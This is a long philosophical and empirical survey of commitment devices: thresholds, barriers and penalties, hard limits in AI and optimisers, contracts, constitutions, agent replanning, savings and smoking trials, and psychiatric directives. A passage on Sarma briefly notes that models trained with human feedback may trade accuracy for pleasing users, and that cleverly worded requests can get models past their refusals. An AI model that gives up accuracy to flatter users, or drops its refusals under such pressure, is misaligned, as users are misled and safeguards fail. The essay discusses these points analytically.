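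| Binding | Drinking worth −20, looks worth 6 | Drinking worth −10, looks worth 6 | Drinking worth −20, looks worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 2 | −1.33 |
| Barrier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 8 | 4 | 4 | −2.67 |
| Price of 8 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −8 |

When the drinking is worth −10, she does better with no binding than with the price, because the temptation no longer does enough harm to justify charging her for seeing her friend. When the drinking looks worth 15, the barrier is the best of the four. The threshold then lets the drinking through but still stops the harmless dinner, so she does worse than with no binding. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because at 13 she would turn down her friend and go out drinking, and at 15 she would never go out.

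An exclusionary reason could do better than any of them. If she refuses to go out for the sake of drinking but accepts other invitations, she gets (4 + 12)/3 = 5.33 in every column. This depends on her recognising which invitations are for drinking. If her companions call a drinking night a birthday party and she believes them, she gets the payoffs in the top row again.

In general, raising a threshold slightly from *c* stops the departures that look worth about *c*, which helps if those departures do more harm than good on average. A threshold therefore suits an agent whose real gains look bigger than her temptations. If the worst temptations look best, she can't judge a departure by how large its gain appears, so she needs a barrier or a rule about which reasons to ignore. If departures rarely do much harm, she may not need a binding.

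If departing has a price, she must also count what she pays when she is right to depart. A price of 6 would still keep her from the drinking in the first column, and would raise her expected value from 1.33 to 2. The loss matters less if the money goes to someone her departure harms.

### Sarma's case for limits that are not weights

This comparison recommends a barrier only when it has the highest expected value. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that anything that counts as an agent must have some limits of a different kind. For Sarma, norms govern an agent, whereas an instrument can at best produce results that happen to satisfy them. Two abilities make the difference:

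- Incommensurability: the agent treats some violations as impermissible, rather than as costs to set against other things.
- Apophatic responsiveness: the agent stops when it is about to cross such a limit, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.

The argument for the ability to stop starts from the fact that attention and reasoning sometimes fail, so an agent needs something to monitor them. If the monitor itself works by reasoning, it relies on the ability it is meant to check and needs its own monitor. Sarma concludes that the monitor must be an alarm that interrupts reasoning directly, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. This ends the regress of monitors, but a direct alarm can still be wrong.

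Sarma mainly criticizes large language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, a second model turns their rankings into a single score, and training adjusts the first model to score higher. Suppose accuracy adds 100 to the score. Sarma argues that the system will then give up accuracy whenever doing so adds 101 for pleasing the user, which makes accuracy a strong preference rather than a hard limit.

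Sarma argues that making the penalty for a violation infinite would not fix this, because such a penalty is mathematically unstable and still leaves the system maximising a score, when it needs a separate category of things it may not do. The instability appears once there is risk, because if a violation has a value of minus infinity, any act with a one in a billion chance of leading to one has an expected value of minus infinity too. The agent then can't rank that tiny risk above a guaranteed violation. A huge but finite penalty avoids this problem, but a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty.

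### Limits inside an optimiser

Constrained optimisation, which maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit, supports part of Sarma's argument. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. Suppose a day's foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and 10 units of risk, and its average daily risk must not exceed 5. It gets the most food by foraging on half of its days.

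Suppose a penalty replaces the limit, so that each unit of risk cancels *p* units of food. A day's foraging is then worth 10 − 10*p*. The animal should forage every day if *p* is below 1 and never if *p* is above 1. If *p* is exactly 1, all patterns are equally good. So no penalty of this kind makes foraging half the time the uniquely best policy.

The example also violates independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing each equally with the same third option. With the limit in place, staying at home every day is better than foraging every day, which is too risky. Mixing each equally with staying at home reverses the preference, because foraging half the time is better than never foraging. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the general point that constrained problems can violate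 independence and continuity, another of the axioms, so they do not always reduce to maximising a single score.

Similar trouble arises in training neural networks. *Position* (2025) gives a simple problem in which no fixed penalty finds the best solution that respects the limit. If the penalty is too small, the solution breaks the limit. If it is any larger, the solution stays much further inside the limit than necessary and so performs worse. Sarma is therefore right that a limit isn't always equivalent to a penalty. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who thinks all goals amount to maximising reward has to reject incommensurable goals.

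But the same mathematics counts against Sarma's stronger claim that optimisers can't have such limits, since a constrained optimiser has one. Sarma calls hard constraints "external management" and says that a constrained system only avoids the items on a list, without recognising the principle behind them. That seems fair about a filter that blocks a system's finished outputs, which restrains the system from outside as the ropes restrained Ulysses. It is less convincing when the constraint shapes the system's policy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses reward for the system's task and a separate logical constraint for the norm, and applies the constraint at every step of improving the policy, so the constraint helps determine what the system tries to do. Sarma allows that it is an open question, for each design, whether a part that doesn't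 optimise can supply the missing ability, so the proof covers only systems that do nothing but maximise.

It is doubtful whether trained language models are such systems. Sarma says humans escape the argument because evolution selected for fitness but produced people who act on their own motives without calculating their fitness. Training might have a similar result, since a model trained with a score need not use that score when it answers. Sarma also points out that cleverly worded requests can get models to do things they normally refuse, and takes this to show that their refusals are only weighted preferences. But people also give way under pressure, and Sarma says they have then failed to use an ability they possess, so giving way can't by itself show that a system lacks the ability.

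Applying Sarma's argument to commitments raises a further problem. An agent can decide on a limit by weighing the pros and cons, then refuse to weigh them again when the time comes. The novelist does this when she calculates that she needs a barrier because drinking looks so attractive, then doesn't reconsider it during the evening.

### When limits conflict

Someone who promises two people to be in different places at noon can't keep both promises. If both are absolute, every option is forbidden. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) handles such cases by giving each norm a weight. Its logic allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, and the agent chooses the decision that violates the smallest total weight of norms. If a promise to visit a patient has weight 5 and a conflicting promise to meet a colleague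 has weight 2, the agent visits the patient.

Only violations count toward the total, so an agent that can comply with every norm will do so, no matter what it could gain by breaking one. The norms therefore act as barriers against ordinary gains, which preserves much of what Sarma wants from a limit. But when norms conflict, the agent weighs the violations against each other, so enough minor norms can outweigh a major one. Someone who thinks the major norm is absolute will not accept this.

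### When the facts are uncertain

Absolute limits are also hard to apply under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected utility theory may have difficulty accommodating them. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him, and you don't know whether he means to kill them. If an absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent applies whenever there is any chance that he is innocent, you may never shoot an attacker, because you can never be certain that he isn't, but if the ban applies only when you are sure of his innocence, it will hardly ever apply.

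A probability threshold avoids both results. For example, the rule might be that you may shoot only if the chance of innocence is below 10 per cent. If there are two such skiers, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that such bans protect individual people, so the threshold should not be applied to the two skiers together, and if you may shoot each, you may shoot both. This is reasonable for duties to other people, but it doesn't carry over easily to commitments about one's own record. Suppose the researcher commits herself never to announce an effect that isn't there, and her test gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of useless treatments.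 If she tests twenty useless treatments, she has about a 64 per cent chance of announcing at least one false effect. She can be sure of keeping her commitment only if she announces nothing.

She can, however, commit herself absolutely to using standard A, because she always knows which standard she is using. A barrier works best on an act that the agent can recognise and control. She can consider the risk of bad outcomes when she decides which acts to rule out, and need not recalculate it each time.

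Sarma's alarm faces the same difficulty. In one example, a plane's instruments contradict one another in a storm. The autopilot carries on, while the human pilot suspends the normal procedure because continuing would be impermissible. But a pilot whose alarm went off at the slightest doubt could never rely on the instruments, and one with a less sensitive alarm would miss real faults, so someone has to decide which errors are worse. A pilot who stops trusting the autopilot also still has to fly the plane, so stopping isn't always an option.

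### Contracts and changed values

Contract law uses both kinds of binding. In common-law countries, a court usually orders someone who breaks a contract to pay damages, but it sometimes orders them to do what they agreed to do. Suppose a seller has agreed to sell a machine for £10,000 to a buyer for whom it is worth £13,000, and someone else then offers £15,000. If the seller only has to pay the first buyer's full loss of £3,000, he will still break the contract, because the second sale brings in £5,000 more. Damages therefore work as a price for breaking the contract, whereas an order to deliver the machine is a hard barrier, at least until the buyer agrees to release him. She could ask for more than £3,000 to release him, and he would then be paying a price that she had set.

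A cost seems especially suitable, compared with a hard barrier, when people's values change. In the novelist's case, each evening had a true worth to her. But if she had come to care more about company than about writing, she might reject the figure of −20 altogether, and a threshold based on her old values would have little appeal. Bagchi (2018) argues in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* that people who are still learning should keep revising their values, and that promises enforce older values at the expense of newer ones. For instance, an employee who has agreed not to criticise her company may later form strong views about the place where she spends most of her time.

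Someone who dislikes being tied to her past can make few promises. But she can hardly avoid contracts in a market economy, so Bagchi argues that a liberal state should not enforce them for the sake of making people consistent. It should enforce them because other people would lose out. She thinks that American law leaves room for changes of mind in several ways:

- The injured party must take reasonable steps to limit her own losses.
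- Damages usually fall short of the full loss. Courts don't compensate people for losses that they can't prove or that nobody could have foreseen, and each side normally pays its own legal costs.
- Bankruptcy lets people escape some of their debts.

Bagchi doesn't claim that judges designed these rules to protect people whose values change. Her argument supports full damages more than incomplete ones. If the first buyer could prove only £1,500 of her loss, the seller would break the contract for an offer of £12,000, even though the machine is worth more than that to the first buyer, and she would pay for part of his change of mind. Bagchi says the competing interests here are "too vague to justify any particular distribution of costs".

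Her reasoning also suggests that breaking a purely private commitment after a change of values should carry no penalty, because no one else loses by it. She lets people who value stability set a higher penalty for themselves.

### Constitutions that are hard to amend

A constitution can bind a country by setting a high threshold for amendments. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, must then ratify it. Germany's Basic Law combines a threshold with a hard barrier. It requires two-thirds majorities for most amendments but forbids any that would affect certain principles, including respect for human dignity.

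These thresholds measure how many people support a change, not how much they would gain from it. They work well against a temptation that appeals to a narrow majority. But in a panic, nearly everyone may support a change, and then a supermajority requirement fails just as the novelist's threshold did when the drinking looked worth 15. The time it takes to ratify an amendment may help, because the panic can pass before then.

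*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) reports that many writers have treated constitutions as a way for a people to bind itself. The American senator John Potter Stockton compared them to chains that men put on in their sane moments. Friedrich Hayek spoke of Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk, but denied that a constitution absolutely limits what the people can do. He thought it made their immediate aims give way to their long-term ones. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested in 1979 that an electorate uses regular elections to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. In 2000 he called this a mistake, having come to think that constitutions may bind people other than their makers, and may not be able to bind anyone.

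Elster's worry about binding others is most serious for a hard barrier, because later citizens never agreed to it and have no lawful way to remove it. A supermajority rule gives them one, but it also lets a minority keep a law that most people reject. In the United States, thirteen states can block a constitutional amendment. Rothwell replies to Elster that a commitment need not be self-imposed. If so, a constitution can be a real commitment for people who never chose it, but that doesn't settle how difficult it should be for them to change it.

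### When to repair, replan or abandon

Amendment rules set a threshold in advance for every proposal. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out how high a threshold should be from the costs of changing a plan. The model describes a software agent that finds partway through a task that its plan no longer works, perhaps because an airline has cancelled a flight it had booked. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one, or abandon the goal. In slightly simplified notation, these options are worth:

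- Repair: V − Δ(d) − R(d) − σD_R(d)
- Replan: V − P − σD_P
- Abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and W is the value the agent gets by giving up, for example by handing the task to a person. The depth of the damage, d, is the share of the remaining actions that have failed or depend on a failed one. Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best one. R(d) and P are the effort needed to work out a repair and a new plan, and D_R(d) and D_P measure how far each would depart from the old plan. The stability price, σ, is the harm that each unit of change does to people or other agents who have relied on the old plan.

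Deeper damage makes repair take more work and its result worse, so there is normally a single depth at which the agent should switch from repairing to replanning. If a new plan would be worth less than W, the agent should abandon the goal instead. In Tewari's baseline figures for a plan of 30 actions, the agent should replan once the damage reaches about 32 per cent of the plan if the stability price σ is 0, and about 65 per cent if σ is 0.25. If σ is above roughly 0.67, repair is better than replanning however deep the damage. Tewari calls this stability lock-in. It resembles a hard barrier against replanning, though the agent may still abandon the goal.

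For damage of a given depth, a repaired plan is worth keeping, even when a new one would suit the agent better, if

σ ≥ (Δ(d) + R(d) − P) / (D_P − D_R(d)).

With the same figures and half the plan damaged, the right-hand side is about 0.12.

The structure of a plan affects how much of it an agent must recheck when an action fails. If each of 30 actions depends on the one before, a failure at a random point means rechecking 15.5 actions on average. If the plan is three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. An agent can therefore make its plans easier to keep by making their parts less dependent on one another.

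Tewari also considers an agent that faces a series of disruptions. Because every revision carries some penalty, the agent should sometimes keep a degraded plan that it would never choose if starting afresh. Each repair may also make the plan more awkward to run and to repair again. Tewari calls this patch debt, and if it grows large enough, the agent should rebuild the plan. Checking how deep the damage goes is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. If the damage is nearly always deep, and replanning is better than giving up, the agent can replan every time without checking.

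Tewari tested the propositions numerically, with 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but not that real agents would do better by following the propositions. Tewari ran no experiments on working agents and fitted no parameters to data, though the model broadly agrees with published comparisons, including a 2026 test of travel-planning agents in which no single strategy was always best. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm that may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

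In the model, an agent should replan at every disturbance if making a new plan takes no time or effort and nobody relies on the old one. This result bears directly on Bratman's planning theory, because his early case for stable plans rested largely on people's limited time to deliberate. Tewari argues that as planning gets easier, other people's reliance becomes the only reason to keep a plan. But the model assumes that a successful new plan is the best one available, so the agent is never tempted by a plan that only looks good. The novelist could make a new plan for her evening in a second, and nobody is relying on her to write. She still has a reason to keep the old plan, because her judgement may be worse when her drinking companions call.

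## What makes commitments hold in people

Having a reason to keep a plan doesn't guarantee that the novelist will keep it. She may know that she judges badly when her drinking companions call, and still go out with them. She could pay a friend to lock her in, promise her publisher a chapter by Friday, or tell herself that if she gives way tonight she will always give way. The first would stop her from going out, while the other two would only make going out less attractive. The methods also differ in whether they still work once she no longer cares what she decided.

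### Locked accounts and forfeited deposits

Economists have tested several commitment devices in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank to offer some of its clients a locked savings account. Each client chose a date or a target sum, and the bank refused withdrawals until she reached it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was the only reason to prefer it. The lock held money already deposited whether or not the client still respected her plan, but she was free to stop making deposits.

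Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a financial penalty instead. Smokers deposited money in an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the bank gave the deposits of those who failed to charity. Smokers could still smoke whenever they liked, but the contract gave them a reason not to as long as they cared about the money, even if they no longer cared about their resolution.

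In a third trial, John (*When Commitment Fails*, 2018) offered people an account that required fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Each client chose the penalty for defaulting, which also went to charity.

| Trial | Binding | Took up the offer | Average effect of the offer | Failed to follow through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | No withdrawals before the goal | 28% | 411 pesos more in the bank after a year | 50% made no deposit after the first |
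| Giné and colleagues | Smokers lose their deposits if they fail a test | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more passed a test after a year | 66% failed the test at six months |
| John | Savers pay a penalty if they default | 27% | 429 pesos more in the bank by the goal date | 55% defaulted |

The averages include people who turned the offer down. In all three trials, the offer helped on average even though half or more of those who accepted it didn't follow through.

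The gain from the locked account was about $8, or roughly 81 per cent of what clients had saved before. Some of it may have come from the marketers' visits rather than the lock. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to encourage saving in another group, without offering the account. Clients who were offered the account saved an average of 288 pesos more than that group, a difference that was not statistically significant, although they were more likely to have increased their savings at all. Of the 62 clients who locked their money until they reached a target sum, only six had reached it after a year.

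The penalty can't fully explain the smoking contract's effect. The surprise test at twelve months came six months after the bank had returned the deposits or given them away, so nobody stood to lose money by failing. Giné and colleagues suggest that a temporary commitment can help people form lasting habits. But in the largest wave of their trial, smokers who declined the contract also did better than the control group. If we count everyone who missed the test as a smoker, 18.4 per cent of those who signed passed, compared with 10.7 per cent of those who declined and 8.5 per cent of the control group. Far more smokers declined than signed, so those who declined account for about two-thirds of the difference between smokers offered the contract and the control group. The contract can't have bound people who never signed it, so their results may be due to chance, or the offer itself may have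 prompted some of them to quit.

J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect on those who signed came from the money and how much from regular visits by the bank's deposit collectors. Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

### Penalties that are too weak

John thinks many savers defaulted because they had chosen penalties that were too small. Suppose a woman expects that skipping her deposits will never look worth more than 100 pesos, so she sets a penalty of 150. If skipping them later looks worth 250, she will default and pay the penalty. She would have done better with a penalty of 300, which would have kept her saving, or with no contract at all. The clients who defaulted paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

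Two findings support this explanation. First, most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan, whereas bad luck would probably have interrupted more of them halfway. Stopping at once would also fit people who had signed up only because a marketer was persuasive, a possibility that John discusses. Second, clients who seemed more aware of their own weakness of will chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. They were also less likely to open an account, perhaps because they saw that only a large penalty would hold them.

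People often fail to keep their commitments. In John's review of earlier studies, only 20 per cent of people who bet on losing weight won their bets, though 63 per cent of those who pledged to visit a gym at least once every 14 days kept the pledge. Follow-through was unusually high in a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which the stakes were large and people set themselves cautious targets.

People may also sign up for commitments with little idea of whether they need them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. The contracts increased exercise, but about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. A need for self-control can't easily explain accepting both, and Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to confusion and mistaken beliefs.

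*Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025), which reports a more recent trial, suggests that a commitment can bind people without putting money at stake. The trial offered men in Malawi either an appointment for an HIV test or a contract under which they would lose money if they didn't get tested. An earlier working paper on the experiment reported that appointments more than doubled the testing rate, while most men who took the financial contract lost their stake. An appointment is a mild form of friction. Missing it costs no money, but the man may feel that someone is expecting him, and the appointment also reminds him to go. Unlike a fine, it probably does little for someone who no longer cares about either the test or the person expecting him.

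### Treating one lapse as a sign of more

Many people give up drinking without a lock or a fine. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), explains how they do it by looking at how they predict their own behaviour. He starts from evidence that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is D days away is now worth

A / (1 + kD)

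where k measures impatience. The value drops steeply over the first few days of delay and then more slowly.

Suppose k is 1, and a man who has resolved to stop drinking can have either a drink tonight, worth 6, or a clear head tomorrow, worth 10. Three days ago, the drink was worth 6/4 = 1.5 to him and the clear head 10/5 = 2, so he preferred to abstain. Tonight the drink is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2 = 5, so he prefers to drink. He has learned nothing new since then, and his preference has reversed only because the drink is now close.

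He faces the same choice every evening. The next table shows the total value to him tonight of following each course every evening.

| Evenings at stake | Drinking every evening | Abstaining every evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.50 | 12.83 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 17.18 |

When he considers four or more evenings together, he prefers to abstain. This depends on the shape of the discounting. If he instead halved a reward's value for each day of delay, he would value drinking over abstaining by a ratio of 6 to 5, however many evenings he added together.

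Judging by what he values tonight, he would do better still if he drank tonight and abstained from tomorrow. Ainslie answers that the drinker has little reason to believe he would abstain, since tomorrow he will be in the same position. If he drinks tonight, he will expect to drink on later evenings too, so he risks losing the benefits of the whole series. Over seven evenings, abstaining on the last six is worth 2.62 more to him than drinking on them, while drinking tonight gains him only 1. Abstaining tonight is therefore worthwhile if a lapse would lower his chance of abstaining on each later evening by more than about 38 percentage points.

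This explains why "never drink" can be easier to keep to than "drink in moderation", where it is harder to tell what counts as a lapse. It also explains the appeal of excuses, which Holton's resolutions are meant to shut out. If the man decides that his birthday doesn't count, he can have a drink without expecting to drink tomorrow. Someone like Sartre's gambler, if he has already broken a dozen resolutions, may have so little confidence left that one more lapse wouldn't lower it further.

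Ainslie's mechanism is a kind of friction, because the man loses confidence in his future behaviour if he lapses. He abstains for the sake of what he can still gain. His earlier resolution helps to define what counts as a lapse, but he doesn't need to think it has any authority.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (Kirby and Guastello, 2001), students chose repeatedly between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They chose the larger one more often when a single choice settled the whole series. The effect was weaker when the experimenters only suggested that today's choice might predict later ones, which is closer to the drinker's situation.

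### Why a lapse should matter

Bratman objects in *Planning and Temptation* (1996) that tonight's choice may be a sign of what the man will do later without influencing it. If he is going to drink tomorrow anyway, abstaining tonight only spares him a sign that he will. Ainslie can answer this only if a lapse tonight affects what the man does tomorrow.

In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole describe one way commitments could hold in people. In their model, people are unsure how much willpower they have and can't reliably remember how strong a past temptation felt. They do remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their past behaviour. If they come to think it is weak, they may stop trying.

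Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that people with strong wills resist on 90 per cent of the evenings when they try, and people with weak wills on 20 per cent. The drinker thinks he is equally likely to be either. If he tries tonight and resists, he should put his chance of resisting tomorrow, if he tries again, at about 77 per cent. If he gives in, he should put it at about 28 per cent. Suppose also that he thinks trying is worthwhile only if his chance of success is above 40 per cent. Then if he gives in tonight, he won't try tomorrow, so the lapse changes what he does as well as being evidence that his will is weak.

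His confidence matters because he is unsure of himself. If he were 99 per cent certain that he had a strong will, his expected chance of success would still be about 85 per cent after a lapse, and he would keep trying. If he thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that he had a strong will, even a success would raise his expected chance to only about 23 per cent, so he would have no confidence worth protecting.

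Ainslie agrees with Bénabou and Tirole that people keep personal rules because a lapse puts later self-control at risk. Bénabou and Tirole also describe what people learn from a lapse, which they use to explain why some rules become too rigid. Someone may refuse a drink at his daughter's wedding, although one drink would do him good, because he fears what it would show about him. Like the novelist who has to pay a penalty for seeing her old friend, he faces a penalty even when breaking the rule would be right.

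### If-then plans

Another method is to decide in advance exactly when and how to act, which psychologists call forming an implementation intention. The novelist might tell herself, "If I have finished dinner, then I will sit down at my desk." According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, such a plan creates a strong link between a situation and a response, so that the situation prompts her to act. She doesn't have to decide again after dinner whether to start.

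An earlier meta-analysis they cite, covering 94 studies and over 8,000 people, found that people with such plans did better by an average of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.65). A newer one, covering 642 tests, found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 58 per cent of the time at the bottom of that range and 68 per cent at the top. The effects were larger when plans took the if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

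Asking people to plan may not be enough when they have to do something repeatedly. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Carrera and colleagues had gym members choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks. These members went no more often than others who had only recorded their past visits. However, choosing days and times is a looser plan than tying a specific action to a specific cue.

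An if-then plan removes no options and carries no penalty, so at most it makes doing something else slightly harder, because the novelist would have to interrupt herself. She needn't think about her earlier decision when the cue arrives. But the role of motivation suggests the plan would do much less for someone who no longer wanted the goal. It might help the researcher who keeps putting off the test she registered, but it would probably not hold her to standard A once she preferred B.

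### A record that others can check

The researcher's registration lets readers compare what she did with what she said she would do. This affects her even if she doesn't respect her earlier plan, as long as she cares what readers think and expects them to check.

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared the plans with the published papers for the studies in the count that Willroth and Atherton cite. All the studies had earned a badge for preregistration, yet nearly all departed from their plans. Of the 16 that disclosed any departures, only one disclosed them all. The departures ranged from inconsistent terminology to changes of statistical analysis after the fact, as APS's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* notes, so some would not have misled anyone.

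Larger samples show the same tendency. APS also reports that van den Akker and colleagues (2023) examined 459 preregistered studies and found that more than half of the articles added or left out hypotheses. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes another analysis, which found that only 15 of 92 published studies fully followed their plans.

Preregistration rules allow researchers to change their plans as long as they disclose the changes, so the departures alone don't show that registration has failed. The lack of disclosure is more worrying, and a badge on the article may make it worse if readers take the badge as proof that someone has checked the study against its plan. Many registered plans also leave out methodological details, and a researcher can hardly depart from a plan that never specified how she would treat her data. When a plan is vague or nobody reads it, registration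 makes departing from it only slightly harder, and whether she keeps to the plan depends mostly on whether she still respects it.

### Consenting in advance to psychiatric treatment

A psychiatric self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, comes much closer to the ropes on the mast. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, may know from experience that she will refuse treatment during a manic episode and do things she later regrets. While she is well, she instructs her doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she objects. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, she can't revoke the directive in the circumstances she wrote it for.

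Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three European countries, sets out the current requirements:

- The patient must be at least 16 and have the mental capacity to make the decision, which an independent physician has to assess.
- She must write the directive in consultation with the professional who treats her.
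- The directive must describe when compulsory treatment should start and what it should consist of.
- It must also state how long the treatment may last and when it has to stop.

Doctors need legal authorisation to act on the directive. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that a judge who authorises compulsory care must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate and a last resort. Authorisation based on a directive can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic episode may have done much of the damage the patient wanted to prevent. This may be one reason the directives are rare. An interview study in the Netherlands, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that few people complete one and that doctors seldom provide compulsory care based on one.

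The law also gives less protection to patients who refuse treatment in advance. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that doctors can override such a refusal if the patient's condition risks serious harm and she meets the legal criteria for compulsory treatment. So how far a patient's earlier decision binds her doctors depends partly on whether it agrees with what the law would already permit.

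*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* surveyed people with the condition through a British charity's mailing list. According to *Survey Study Examines Reasons For Endorsing Self-Binding Directives*, 932 people completed the survey and 565 explained their views in their own words. Of those 565, 82 per cent endorsed the directives, and 89 per cent of these endorsers gave as their main reason that their thinking and decisions become distorted when they are unwell.

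The respondents chose to take part, reported their own diagnoses, and were mostly white British, so the figures may not hold for patients in general. Approving of the idea is also different from being glad afterwards that doctors used force. But their reason for approving is informative. They thought illness would make them worse judges, which is close to Ferrero's conditions for relying on a past decision. They didn't claim that an earlier decision always outranks a later one, and their reason doesn't support binding someone who has calmly changed her mind about treatment.

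For the same reason, the timing of doctors' intervention matters a good deal. A directive is most useful early in an episode, before the patient has harmed herself or anyone else, but that is also when it is hardest to be sure she has lost the capacity to decide.

### Effectiveness and authority

The savings trials measured success by the goals people had when they signed up. This assumes that the earlier goal should prevail, which makes sense if the only obstacle is temptation. Nearly half of the clients with locked accounts were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta. But suppose one of them came to care more about her daughter's schooling than about the party, and wanted the money for fees. The bank made no exception for a change of mind, so it would have kept her account locked. The trial would then have recorded higher savings, even though she might have had no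 reason to want the lock to work.

Failure is also poor evidence of whether a commitment has authority. Two-thirds of the smokers who signed a contract failed their test, which shows that the resolution and the money together were not enough to make them keep the resolution. They may still have had a reason to keep it.

Evidence of this kind can still bear on the philosophical views where they rely on facts about people. Bratman's no-regret condition depends on how an agent will see her choice once the plan is over, and researchers can ask people about this. When John offered savers a second round, their responses suggested that many had taken the first contract by mistake. In the locked-account trial, 110 accounts reached their chosen date within a year, and clients left their savings in all but one. This suggests approval, though some clients may not have bothered to collect their money,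 since half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit of about $2.

The default rates are also relevant to the time-slice view's advice to treat a past decision as evidence from a calmer and better-informed self. The savers in John's study were presumably calm when they chose their penalties, and most still chose badly. If John is right about the cause, they misjudged how strongly they would be tempted, but they may still have been right about what was worth saving for.

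## How software agents keep or drop commitments

Designers of software agents have to decide when an agent should stick to its plan. A robot that rethinks its plan at every step gets little done, and one that never rethinks it may keep working on something that has become pointless. In 1988 Bratman and two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned his planning theory into a design for an agent that avoids both faults. Their design led to a family of "belief-desire-intention" agents, which store the plans they have committed to separately from their beliefs and desires.

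### The filter and its override

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes the original design. A filter checks each new option against the agent's current plans and discards it if they conflict, so the agent spends no time evaluating it. A second component, the filter override, lets some conflicting options through. Suppose an agent has booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and one of its favourite artists then announces a concert in Washington. By default, the filter discards the concert. If the override lets it through, the agent compares the two trips and may still choose New York.

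Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) defined commitment by the conditions for giving it up. In their account, an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something it believes isn't yet true, and will keep wanting it until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. They also allowed goals to have an escape condition, which lets the agent drop them once it believes its reason for having them no longer holds.

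Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three kinds of agent by when they drop an intention, such as a robot's intention to deliver a parcel. A blindly committed robot keeps trying until it believes it has delivered the parcel. A single-minded robot also gives up if it comes to believe that delivery is impossible. An open-minded robot keeps the intention only while delivering the parcel is still one of its goals, whereas a single-minded one carries on even when it no longer wants to deliver it. These definitions cover how each agent behaves, but not whether that behavior is rational.

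### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Marc Ringuette (1990) tested the filter in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to keep working on the hole it has chosen. Their override makes the agent reconsider its choice if a new hole is worth more than the current one by at least a set margin.

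This test takes much less computation than working out which hole is better. To compare holes, the more sophisticated agent divides each hole's points by the distance from the agent to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points, two steps away, with the only tile it needs one step beyond. That hole scores 5/(2 + 2) = 1.25. A hole worth 9 points then appears ten steps away, with its tile two steps from it. The new hole is worth 4 points more, so if the margin is 3 points, the override makes the agent compare the two. But the new hole scores only 9/(10 + 4) = 0.64, so the agent keeps its plan and has wasted a little effort.

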